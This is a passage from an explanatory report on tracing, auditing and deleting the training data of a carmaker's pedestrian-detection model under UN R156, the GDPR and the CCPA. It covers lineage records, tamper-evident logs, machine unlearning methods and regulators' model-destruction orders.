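An RXSWIN alone doesn't identify a model, because it has to change only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. Detectors 5.3 and 5.4 could therefore share one, and only the version numbers and hashes in the register would distinguish them. The carmaker also needs the cars' installation reports, because a list of target vehicles doesn't prove that each car installed the update.

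The register links a car to the exact file it runs, but not to the training data. The manufacturer has to document the purpose of an update and confirm that it passed verification and validation, but doesn't have to document which data it used for training. The hypothetical carmaker could therefore retrain its detector on entirely different clips and record only a new version and a new hash.

Later amendments make the rules for tracing software more precise. WP.29 adopted the first major revision in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), and the European Commission (2025) explains that such acts enter into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months. A paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the revision as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that a manufacturer assesses during an update to registered cars, unless it plans no updates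 for that system. A further proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require manufacturers to tell testers which hardware and software affect a car's performance, including in emergency braking. Neither change covers the training data. China supports a separate UN rule on vehicle data security, but its proposed framework isn't due until February 2028.

### A lineage record for one clip

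The carmaker has to build the rest of the chain itself. Its record for one clip might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source token | K7Q2-M9, in place of the VIN |
| Time and place | 14 October 2026, 18:00–19:00; town street |
| Legal ground | Owner: consent, text version 4. People outside: legitimate interest, assessment version 2 |
| Purpose | Detecting pedestrians at dusk in current models |
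| Transformations | In the car: 300 frames cut to 20, position coarsened. On the server: faces and plates replaced, tool version 3.1 |
| Recipient | Labelling firm, 16 October |
| Label version | 1: "bin". 2: "child" |
| Dataset version | Dusk-12 with label 1; Dusk-13 with label 2 |
| Content hash | 9c41…07e2 |
| Model version | Detector 5.3 from Dusk-12; detector 5.4 from Dusk-13 |
| Retention | Review by 14 October 2027 |

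The record leaves out the date of the owner's consent because someone could identify the owner by matching an exact date and time against the customer files. The dated proof of consent therefore belongs with the key that links tokens to VINs.

If a model drew the bounding boxes, the record should name that model too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model trained on another model's outputs derives from both that model and the dataset. A detector can therefore pick up mistakes that the labeling model learned from footage outside the detector's own training set.

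Standard tools can do much of the tracing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common combination in which DVC pins the exact contents of every input file and MLflow logs the settings and results of each training run. W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance, lets different tools exchange such records. For a carmaker, DVC and MLflow together trace data only from the server onwards, although the survey describes the result as full lineage. The carmaker has to supply the source token and the legal ground itself.

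### Tracing forwards and backwards

Suppose a car in Munich fails to brake for a child crouching in the road. Investigators read the car's software version and look it up in the Regulation No. 156 register, which lists detector 5.3. The lineage record shows that 5.3 was trained on the dataset Dusk-12. They search Dusk-12 for similar scenes and find a crouching child labelled "bin". The label was corrected in Dusk-13, which was used to train detector 5.4. Installation reports show which cars have not yet received 5.4.

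When an owner makes a request, the carmaker starts by looking up her tokens, then finds her clips and follows them to the labelling firm, the datasets and the models. It can then answer an access request or start work on a deletion request. The copy it gives her must not harm other people's rights, so she should get the version with replaced faces. If the labelling firm has had a breach, the same records show which clips it held that week.

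Training data often becomes untraceable when a model passes from one company to another. If the parts supplier trains the camera's model on its own data, the carmaker receives only the trained model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* suggests lineage attestations, which are signed, machine-checkable statements about what went into a model. A supplier could use one to certify that every clip in its dataset has a recorded legal ground, without revealing the clips. The signature proves only who made the statement, so the carmaker still needs a contractual right to check whether it is true.

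### How can a company show that nobody changed the records?

A company under investigation has a motive to alter its records, and hash functions make such changes detectable. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different number. Re-encoding a video also changes its hash, so each transformation needs a record that links the old hash to the new one.

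An append-only log never overwrites an entry, so when an annotator corrects "bin" to "child", the log keeps the first entry and adds a second. To protect the whole log, software can combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. For example, if four records have hashes A, B, C and D, the software hashes A and B together to get E, C and D to get F, and E and F to get a single root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the carmaker gives an auditor that record with D and E. The auditor calculates C from the record, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the result differs from the root the auditor already holds, something has changed. For a year's 10.4 million clips, the proof needs only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

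The auditor must already have the root, because a carmaker that controls the entire log could otherwise change a record and rebuild the tree. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, store each root on a blockchain as a public, dated record. A dated copy deposited with an outside testing body would work just as well for a carmaker.

These methods can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it or reveal a clip that nobody logged. The carmaker can check for omissions by comparing the number of uploads its servers accepted with the number of new entries. *VidaForge* (2026), a system for preparing video datasets, still writes a row with an explicit error when a processing step fails, so the failed clip stays in the records.

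A log that nobody can alter is also a bad place for personal data that the carmaker may have to erase. In its 2025 draft guidelines, the EDPB advised companies to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The log should therefore contain only hashes. Before hashing each record, the software can add a long random number and store it with the record outside the log. Once the carmaker deletes both the record and the number, nobody can test guesses about the record against the remaining hash.

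### Coverage and cost

In a small research collection, it is easy to trace every item back to its source. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset, contains ten clean clips and 600 deliberately degraded versions of them, and its metadata links every degraded clip to the original video. There appears to be no published figure for how much of a carmaker's fleet data can be traced this way.

Interviews suggest that data lineage has gaps. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. One said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". Teams were responsible for individual sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the chain between them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Sixteen interviews are too few to show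 how common this is, but the carmaker would be wise to put one engineer in charge of the whole chain. Shahlaei and Berente cite vehicle manufacturers as an example of companies that must appoint a data protection officer. That officer can check the lineage but shouldn't manage it, because the GDPR forbids assigning the officer tasks that create a conflict of interest.

The storage and computing time needed for tracing depend mostly on how much detail the carmaker records. At one kilobyte per clip, a year's records take about 10 gigabytes, compared with 65 terabytes for the ten-second clips themselves. Recording what happens inside the training run requires far more storage and computing time. *ProvQML* (2026) measured this for simple statistical models. Capturing the provenance of a logistic regression on a spam dataset increased the running time about fivefold, from 54 to 272.80 seconds.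 A linear regression on bicycle-sharing data produced 5.2 million provenance entries.

If a carmaker trains a detector by passing a million clips through it 100 times, a log of every use has 100 million entries. The carmaker can instead save the dataset version, the program version and the random seed, which is the number that sets the order in which the program draws the clips. Engineers can then reconstruct when the program used a particular clip.

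Neither kind of log shows how much a clip influenced the model. Chen and colleagues estimate this from copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints:

I(train → test) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, test) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, train)

The sum runs over the checkpoints *c*, where θ_c is the model's parameters at a checkpoint and ∇ℓ is the gradient of its error on a clip. Suppose there are two parameters and one checkpoint, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) for the crouching child that the car missed and (−0.4, 0.2) for the clip labelled "bin". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −0.12 − 0.02 = −0.14. The negative score means training on the "bin" clip pushed the model away from recognising the child.

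Chen and colleagues tested their system on two medical datasets and report that it preserved the models' predictive performance with a practical amount of computation. The influence scores require the most computation. With five checkpoints and a million clips, the carmaker would need to compute five million gradients, which is at least as much work as five extra passes through the training set. That is reasonable after a serious accident, but too much to do routinely.

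### Can a clip be traceable without exposing the driver?

A record that lets the carmaker find one driver's clips also keeps those clips linkable to her. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) observed more generally in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that auditability usually reduces privacy. The size of the reduction depends on how the carmaker links the clips to the driver.

Hashing the VIN would protect drivers poorly, though Chen and colleagues do the equivalent with their users' identities. There are only 100,000 cars, so anyone with a list of their VINs could hash them all in about a second and match the results to the clips. The carmaker needs random codes, or a keyed hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key.

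| Method | Can the carmaker find an owner's clips? | What can someone who steals only the archive link? |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent code per car, with the table kept separately | Yes, with one lookup | All clips from the same car |
| A new token each week, with the key kept separately | Yes, with 52 calculations per year of clips | The two clips from one week |
| No code at all | No | Only clips whose images or other details match |

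If cars have permanent codes, a thief who steals the archive gets a history of each car, and a few known times and places can reveal whose it is. Tokens that change every week largely prevent this. The key holder calculates each token from the secret key, the VIN and the week, and can repeat the calculation when an owner makes a request. The key holder can also count each car's clips, which the carmaker needs to do to limit poisoning, and give the training team only a list of clips to exclude. Two clips may still be linkable if both show the same driveway.

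Weekly tokens are the best of these methods for clips that the carmaker still needs to trace. They work only if the people who hold the key can't open the archive and the training team can't obtain the key. The clips remain personal data for the carmaker, because its own staff can reverse the process. The list of target vehicles under Regulation No. 156 needs to be kept separate in a similar way, since it links VINs to software for years and doesn't need to contain source tokens.

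Anonymisation works much better for brake-pedal statistics than for video clips. Full anonymisation would free the carmaker from access requests, but removing the code from street video doesn't make it anonymous. Without the code, the carmaker also couldn't find other clips from a car that had sent a poisoned one.

Article 11 of the GDPR covers data that is still personal but that the company can't match to a person. If its purposes don't require it to identify people, a company need not keep or collect extra information merely to comply with the GDPR. If it can demonstrate that it can't identify the person making a request, it must tell her so where possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, don't apply unless she supplies information that lets the company identify her data. The CCPA similarly doesn't require a business to keep information in linkable form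 just to answer requests.

A carmaker can't rely on Article 11 while it holds the key, because the key lets it identify the owner. Destroying the key early would reduce the risk to her, but Article 11 doesn't suspend the duty to prove consent or her right to withdraw it. A carmaker that relies on consent for training should therefore keep the link as long as it keeps the clip. It could also let each car generate its own tokens and give the owner the only copy of the key. She could then present her tokens to have her clips found, unless she lost the key.

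Source tokens don't help find footage of a pedestrian, because they identify only the car that filmed it. A woman who knows she crossed a particular street at half past six could supply that information under Article 11 of the GDPR, but the reduced record contains only the hour and "town street". With 200,000 clips a week, mostly recorded in the daytime and evening, well over a thousand could match the hour, and staff would have to watch footage of many other people to look for her. Storing exact times and positions would make the search quick but would also make everyone else in the archive easier to find.

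## What must happen to a model when data has to be deleted?

Deleting a clip from a training set doesn't change the models already trained on it. When the invented carmaker has to delete data, it must remove the copies and then check whether it must also change or withdraw a model. That depends on why the data must be deleted and, in most cases, on whether the model itself contains personal data.

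| Reason for deletion | Clips, labels, backups and processors' copies | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | All her data, unless an exception applies | GDPR: if it contains her personal data. CCPA: if it can output personal information |
| Withdrawn consent or objection (GDPR) | All data that has no other legal ground | Past training stays lawful, but a model that contains her data needs a ground |
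| End of retention period | Everything past its date, without a request | A model that contains personal data needs its own end date |
| Regulator's order | Whatever the order covers | The order can include the model |

### An owner's request

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure only on certain grounds. The most relevant are that the person has withdrawn consent, the person has successfully objected, the company no longer needs the data, or the company used it unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay and normally answer within a month.

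The carmaker uses the lineage record to find an owner's clips, which number 104 a year. It has to delete the videos and whatever it made from them, such as bounding boxes, category labels, thumbnails and entries in search indexes. If any of the clips are in a test set, engineers have to rerun older detectors on the reduced set before they can compare scores fairly. The carmaker must also instruct its labelling firm and cloud host to delete their copies.

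Deleting data from backups is harder, because engineers often can't remove single clips from a compressed archive. The GDPR has no special rule for backups. A carmaker can sensibly let them expire on a short cycle and keep a list of deleted clip numbers, so that it can delete those clips again whenever it restores a backup. In California, section 7022 of the regulations published by CalPrivacy expressly lets a business wait to delete data from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a sale, a disclosure or a commercial purpose. Training a new model on the archive would therefore end the delay.

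A business in California has 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 if it explains why it needs longer. It can comply by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the information. The carmaker might therefore keep a clip of a motorway after destroying every link to the owner, but a clip that shows her driveway would still identify her.

California's right to delete covers only information that a business collected "from the consumer", according to the statute's text in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers' Right to Delete Personal Information*. An insurer that bought a driver's braking data from the carmaker did not collect it from the driver, so the right does not cover the insurer's copy. However, if the driver asks the carmaker to delete the data, the carmaker must also tell the insurer to delete it, unless notifying the insurer is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

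Both laws have exceptions. Under the GDPR, a company may keep data that it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, such as a lawsuit after a crash. It may also keep data for research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair the work. The carmaker could hardly argue that erasing one owner's clips would do so, since they make up 0.001% of a year's uploads.

The CCPA's eight exceptions to the duty to delete include recalls, security, and debugging to repair errors that impair "existing intended functionality". If the current detector missed a child in a clip, the debugging exception lets the carmaker keep the clip while engineers look for the fault. It doesn't let the carmaker keep clips just to make the detector better in general. The carmaker's best argument for continued training is the exception for internal uses that the consumer would expect from her relationship with the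 business, but the argument is weak if the carmaker mentioned the upload only deep in a privacy notice. A business that relies on an exception has to explain it in detail, delete everything else and use what it keeps only for the purpose that exception allows.

Article 17 of the GDPR applies to personal data in any form, so it can apply to a model. If a driver-recognition system stores one embedding per driver, the carmaker can easily delete the embedding of a driver who requests erasure. The network that produces the embeddings may still have learned from her drives, so it must be assessed separately for her personal data. If a pedestrian detector is anonymous, Article 17 doesn't apply to it.

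An earlier, broader version of California's Assembly Bill 1008 listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008*. The enacted wording, which the law firm Willkie (2024) quotes, includes only AI systems that can output personal information, so a deletion request probably applies to a video generator but not to a pedestrian detector.

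### Withdrawn consent and objections

If an owner withdraws her consent after detector 5.4 has been trained on her clips, that training remains lawful. The carmaker can't use the clips for detector 5.5, though, and must delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. The EDPB's guidelines on consent don't allow a company to switch to legitimate interest afterwards to continue the same processing. If detector 5.4 contains her personal data, storing and running it counts as further processing, which her consent no longer covers.

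If a pedestrian objects under Article 21 of the GDPR to the use of footage of her, the carmaker must stop using it unless it has compelling grounds to refuse. While the carmaker checks whether it has such grounds, she can demand that it store the footage without using it.

Deletion requests are much easier to meet before training than after it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a training set and using it, so that people can exercise their rights first. If the carmaker holds every clip for 30 days before training, it can meet any deletion request in that period by deleting files. The EDPB also suggests offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts, and erasing data on request even where no ground in Article 17 applies. Both measures go beyond the GDPR's requirements, so they can help a company in the balancing test for legitimate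 interest.

California has no general right to object to in-house training. A car owner there has to request deletion instead, and that doesn't stop the car from uploading new clips later.

### The end of a retention period

When a retention period ends, the carmaker has to delete the data without being asked. If it deletes unlabelled clips after 90 days but keeps each backup for a year, a clip can survive in a backup for about 15 months. The retention period it gives customers should include that time. Its contracts should also require the labelling firm to delete its copies of the clips once it has returned the labels.

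An anonymous detector can stay in use without retraining after its training clips expire. A model that contains personal data needs its own end date. For a system that recognises the driver of a leased car, the end of the lease is an obvious choice.

### A regulator's order

European data protection authorities can order a company to erase data it used unlawfully. The CJEU confirmed in March 2024, in a case about a Hungarian municipality, that they can do so even if nobody has asked for erasure.

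According to the EDPB, an authority can also order the deletion of a model, but it should first consider narrower measures, such as erasing only the part of the dataset that the company used unlawfully. If the company can't separate that part, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The authority may consider factors such as the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and what the company could do itself to remedy the infringement, for example by retraining the model. A carmaker whose lineage records show which clips were unlawful is therefore less likely to lose its whole dataset.

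Unlawful training also raises doubts about the model's later use. The EDPB discusses three scenarios, all limited to training without a valid legal ground:

1. The model contains personal data, and the company that trained it also uses it. Suppose the carmaker trains a driver-recognition system without a valid ground and installs it in its own cars. Authorities decide case by case whether the later use is lawful. If the carmaker relies on legitimate interest for that use, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. If an authority orders it to delete the data, it can't go on using that data in the model.
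2. The model contains personal data, and another company uses it. Suppose the carmaker buys the system from a supplier. It must make an appropriate check of where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. A supplier's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law helps, but doesn't settle the matter.
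3. The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. The company has to prove that the model is anonymous. New personal data that the model handles in the car still needs its own legal ground.

The third scenario helps a carmaker most, but it isn't a complete defence. The EDPB adds that authorities can still impose measures for the original training, and refers back to its passage on those measures, which include deleting the model. An authority could therefore accept that a detector is anonymous and still order its deletion because of how the carmaker built it. Whether that would be proportionate is a separate question.

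### Model destruction orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in practice by ordering a company to destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order gave Everalbum ninety days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from its app, and the company later confirmed that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

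This definition depends on how the company built the model, not on whether the model reveals anything about anyone or how much of the training data was improper. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists similar orders against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast between 2022 and 2024. It adds that the remedy has barely appeared in litigation, so the orders show what companies agreed to in settlements more than what a court would impose.

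The closest precedent for vehicle data is the FTC's order against the location broker X-Mode, now called Outlogic. It required the company to destroy its old location data and any products developed from that data. According to Inside Privacy's account of the proposed order, those products included models and algorithms, and Outlogic could keep data if it obtained consent or deidentified the data.

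The FTC's *Decision and Order* against General Motors, issued on 13 January 2026, gave GM 180 days to delete the driving and location data it had kept. That includes data "generated algorithmically" from vehicle data, which would cover a driving score linked to a customer. But it has no clause on the models that produce such scores. It defines deletion as removing information so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business, which fits files much better than a model's parameters. GM may also keep data it needs to develop products, as it may under California's later settlement.

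GM also had to ask the companies that received the data to delete it. GM can't sell or share data with any of them again until that company confirms that it received the request, but the company doesn't have to confirm that it deleted the data. The order doesn't cover ratings models that the brokers may have built in the meantime. The FTC first announced the GM complaint in January 2025, under the same leadership that had pursued Outlogic, so a change of government doesn't explain the difference between the two cases.

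Companies sometimes delete models without being ordered to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The settlement didn't require this (Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*). Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, but the evidence that it deleted the models is its statement to a congresswoman's office (PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026)).

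### Full retraining

The surest way to remove a clip's influence is to retrain the model without it, starting from parameters that the clip never affected. If engineers produce detector 5.5 by continuing to train detector 5.4, the new version inherits whatever 5.4 learned from the deleted clip. The clip can also influence a new model through labels, if an older model that learned from the clip generated the bounding boxes for other clips.

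A carmaker that retrains its model from scratch every six months can leave out deleted clips at almost no extra cost. But an owner who requests deletion may wait nearly six months for the next retraining, and if the model contains her personal data, that wait is hard to reconcile with a duty to act without undue delay. Retraining after every request would avoid the wait but would be enormously expensive.

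### Sharded training

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method of exact removal in *Machine Unlearning*. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Engineers divide the training set into shards, so that each item is in only one.
2. They train a separate model on each shard.
3. They divide each shard into slices, add the slices to the training one after another, and save the model before each addition.
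4. In use, the system combines the models' outputs, for example by a vote.

To remove an item, engineers retrain only the model for its shard, starting from the copy they saved before adding its slice.

The saving depends on where the clips are. Suppose the invented carmaker uses 20 equal shards and a full training run takes ten days, so one shard takes half a day. If clips go to shards at random, each clip misses a given shard with probability 19/20, and the expected number of shards that *m* clips touch is

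20 × (1 − 0.95^*m*).

The formula gives an average of 19.9 shards for one owner's 104 clips, so the carmaker has to retrain almost everything. If it instead assigns each car to a shard, all her clips are in one shard, and the same formula gives the average number of shards to retrain when *m* owners' data must be deleted.

| Request | Shards to retrain | Time, without slices |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, clips scattered at random | 19.9 | Almost 10 days |
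| One owner, clips grouped by car | 1 | 12 hours |
| 20 owners together, grouped by car | 12.8 | 6.4 days |
| 100 owners together, grouped by car | 19.9 | Almost 10 days |

Handling 20 deletion requests together takes less time than handling them one by one, which would take ten days in total. But if just one owner in a thousand asks for deletion, that makes 100 requests, and grouping them saves almost nothing. Grouping doesn't help pedestrians much either, because someone filmed by fifty different cars would appear in about 18.5 shards.

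Clips can be grouped by car without the permanent vehicle code that weekly tokens avoid, because the key holder can attach only a shard number to each clip. With 5,000 cars in each shard, the number reveals little about which car sent the clip.

Kris Shrishak's *AI: Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (2024) describes a further refinement of sharding, in which the company puts the data that people are most likely to want deleted into one shard, so that deletions require retraining on fewer shards. This expert report was written for the EDPB but doesn't necessarily reflect its official position. A carmaker could, for example, keep customers' clips apart from staged scenes. Predicting which individual customers will ask for deletion would be a bad idea, because it would require profiling them.

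Sharding reduces accuracy. If the carmaker divides a million clips among 20 models, each learns from 50,000. On the learning curve used earlier for the detector, a single model would miss 12.8% of pedestrians instead of 8.2%, and combining the models might recover only part of the loss. The car would also have to run 20 models on every frame. Engineers could train one small model to imitate all 20, but they would have to repeat this after each deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues measured retraining speed-ups of 4.63 times on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times on pictures of house numbers. On ImageNet, which is harder, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, with a small loss of accuracy.

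### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model so that it resembles one that never had the deleted data. One method estimates how far the data moved the parameters and moves them back:

w_new = w + H⁻¹·g

Here *g* is the gradient of the model's error on the deleted item, and *H* measures how sharply the error on the remaining data curves around *w*. Suppose a model is a single number that predicts how many times any driver brakes hard in a week. Three drivers braked hard 2, 4 and 9 times, so the best prediction under squared error is their average, 5. The third driver asks for her data to be deleted. Her gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature for the other two drivers is 2. The new value is 5 + (−4)/2 = 3, which is the average of the remaining counts, 2 and 4.

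The correction is exact here because squared error has a simple shape. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo et al., 2020) proves guarantees for data removal from linear models. A camera model has millions of parameters and a more irregular error surface, so engineers use rougher methods, such as training the model to do worse on the deleted clips and then training it briefly on the rest to restore its accuracy.

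Researchers test unlearning by comparing the model with models retrained without the data. In one test, membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether the deleted clip was once in the training set. If the attacker can, the clip still influences the model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Jamie Hayes and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual version of this test, which applies the same attack to every item, is too easy to pass. Attacks tailored to each item revealed much more remaining influence in both image and language models. Some methods protected certain deleted items but made others more vulnerable, and unlearning could also worsen privacy for people whose data stayed in the set. A good average result therefore doesn't guarantee that the influence of a particular owner's deleted data is gone.

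Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They planted altered examples in the training data, asked several unlearning methods to remove them, and checked whether the effects disappeared. None of the methods reliably removed the effects, even with ample computing power, whereas retraining without the examples did. A carmaker could run this test on its own detector by adding faint, known noise to a few staged clips. The result also means it shouldn't rely on approximate unlearning to repair a poisoned detector.

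Compressing a model can also restore knowledge it was supposed to lose. Engineers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it fits onto a small chip. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After compression to four bits, they retained 83%. The figures may differ for a detector, but the carmaker should test the compressed version that its cars run.

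Testing the finished model can't prove that data was unlearned. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Anvith Thudi and colleagues, 2022) points out that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so a company could claim to have unlearned an item without changing anything. The paper concludes that an auditor has to check the procedure itself. On this evidence, approximate unlearning is a reasonable way to reduce risk until the next full retraining, but a poor basis for telling an owner that her data is gone. The EDPB lists such techniques as possible extra safeguards, but that doesn't mean it accepts them as erasure.

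### Cars that still run the old model

Once the carmaker has a clean detector, it still has to replace the old one in 100,000 cars. If 92% install the update within a month, 8,000 cars still run the old model. Some are parked in garages without a signal, and some owners postpone every update. Even an updated car may keep the old model in memory, because Regulation No. 156 requires that a car can restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an update fails.

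If the old detector is anonymous, these copies create no erasure problem. If it contains personal data, the carmaker should send the update promptly, track which cars have installed it and have workshops update the rest. It can't responsibly switch off emergency braking in cars that haven't been updated. It also can't responsibly release a retrained detector before testing it, because a model trained without the deleted clips may miss pedestrians that the old one detected. A regulator that orders a model's destruction has to allow time for testing and installation. Everalbum's ninety-day deadline was better suited to software on a company's own servers than to a fleet of cars.

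### Is deleting the source data enough?

In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. On that view, people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs, and unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB rejected the general claim about storage a few months later, but under its third scenario the result is similar for any model that a company can prove is anonymous.

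Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, took the opposite position in 2021, arguing that a company that collects data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with it. Her argument applies even if the algorithm reveals nothing about any person, because the aim is to remove the incentive to collect data illegally. Deleting only the source data does little to remove that incentive, because a carmaker that has finished training has already got most of the value out of its clips.

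The usual objection is that destroying a model can be far out of proportion to the wrong. Jotwell reports that the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend criticises the remedy for this reason. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, a few improperly obtained pictures among millions would be enough to require a model's destruction. Destroying a pedestrian detector could also harm pedestrians.

Separating an owner's request from a regulator's order makes the two positions easier to reconcile. If an owner wants her lawfully collected clips deleted, and tests aimed at those clips find no trace of them in the detector, deleting the source data should be enough, because retraining the detector would give her no further protection. The case for Slaughter's view is much stronger when a carmaker has built a detector largely on footage it had no right to use. An order to retrain on lawful data by a fixed date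 would then take away the carmaker's benefit from that footage without leaving cars unable to detect pedestrians.

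## Who can audit the pipeline, and what must they be shown?

Privacy regulators and vehicle approval authorities can both check a carmaker's claim that it has deleted a clip or retrained a model. Individuals can check some of what concerns them.

| Who checks | What they may demand | When | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | Any information it needs, and access to data, premises and equipment | At any time, with or without a complaint | Orders to change, stop or erase; fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
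| CalPrivacy | Risk assessment reports; other records through an audit or subpoena | Reports within 30 days of a request; audits with or without warning | Fines per violation; orders to change practices |
| California Attorney General | Risk assessment reports; other records through a subpoena | Reports within 30 days of a request; other records during an investigation | A lawsuit for penalties and an injunction |
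| Vehicle approval authority | Evidence about cyber risk in the organisation and the vehicle type | Before approval and at any time afterwards | Refusal or loss of approval |
| Individual | Her own data and, in some cases, an explanation of an automated decision | On request, with an answer due in one month (GDPR) or 45 days (CCPA) | A complaint; under the GDPR, also a lawsuit |

Vehicle approval authorities and data protection authorities are each responsible for only part of the pipeline. In a CSMS audit, an approval authority or the testing body it appoints (called a technical service) may examine how well the hypothetical carmaker protects its clip archive without checking whether it was allowed to collect the clips. A data protection authority does check that, but it has no power over a dangerous detector trained on anonymous data.

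### Inspections and the DPIA

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority audit a company's processing and, within the limits of national procedural law, enter its premises. The authority can also order the company to hand over all the information the authority needs for its tasks, which can include training logs, source code and a copy of the model. These powers also cover processors, so an investigation of the carmaker can start at its labelling firm.

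An inspector is likely to ask early for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written risk analysis. Failing to prepare one can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. The maximum fine for refusing an inspector access is twice as high, so a company without a DPIA should admit it.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It names three cases, and vehicle pipelines can fall under each of them:

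- Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, such as 100,000 cars that film streets.
- Large-scale use of special categories of data, such as physiological signals for a drowsiness detector.
- Systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An insurer's driver score may qualify.

National authorities also publish lists of processing that always needs a DPIA. The German list includes the large-scale central collection of images from mobile cameras in public places and gives vehicle sensor data used to improve automated driving as an example. The EDPB advises companies to do the DPIA early in the design phase, when engineers can still change what the cars send.

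A DPIA must contain at least four things. For the pedestrian detector, they could look like this:

1. A description of the processing and its purpose: which cars film, what triggers an upload, who labels the clips, and the legitimate interest the carmaker relies on.
2. An assessment of necessity and proportionality: why the detector needs street footage, and why it needs this many clips.
3. An assessment of the risks to people: an annotator recognises a neighbour, a thief reconstructs an owner's journeys, or an attacker extracts training data from the model.
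4. The measures against those risks: altered faces, weekly tokens, short retention and tests of the finished model.

The carmaker must ask its data protection officer for advice on the DPIA and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the carmaker must consult the authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases. If no high risk remains, the DPIA can stay in the carmaker's files until somebody asks for it. The carmaker must review the DPIA when the risk changes, for example when engineers add the label "wheelchair user".

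### The Volkswagen test car

In 2019, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg because they noticed unusual attachments on it, which turned out to be cameras. The car was filming surrounding traffic to test and train a driver-assistance system meant to prevent accidents. Volkswagen also used the recordings to analyse errors.

In July 2022, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, fined the company €1.1 million. The authority's statement, LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022), lists four breaches:

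- The car lacked its magnetic signs with a camera symbol and the information that Article 13 requires, such as who was filming, why, and how long the company would keep the data. The authority put this down to an oversight.
- Volkswagen had no processor contract under Article 28 with the company that carried out the drives.
- It had not conducted a DPIA.
- Its records of processing under Article 30 did not explain its technical and organisational security measures.

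The authority rated each breach low in severity. Volkswagen cooperated, corrected the faults promptly and accepted the fine. Because the data crossed borders, the authority involved its counterparts in other European countries before issuing the fine.

Barbara Thiel, who headed the authority, did not object to the research drives or to the collection and further processing of personal data. She took into account that the system was meant to make roads safer. Volkswagen paid €1.1 million because it lacked a sign, a contract and the right documents.

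The industry can also cite the statement as official support for filming the public to train driver assistance. But the authority was judging test cars, and it noted that the faults were unrelated to production vehicles. It might judge 100,000 customers' cars without signs differently. Volkswagen's privacy notice for its test cars lists recordings of people, vehicles, number plates and the lettering on shops.

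### California's risk assessments

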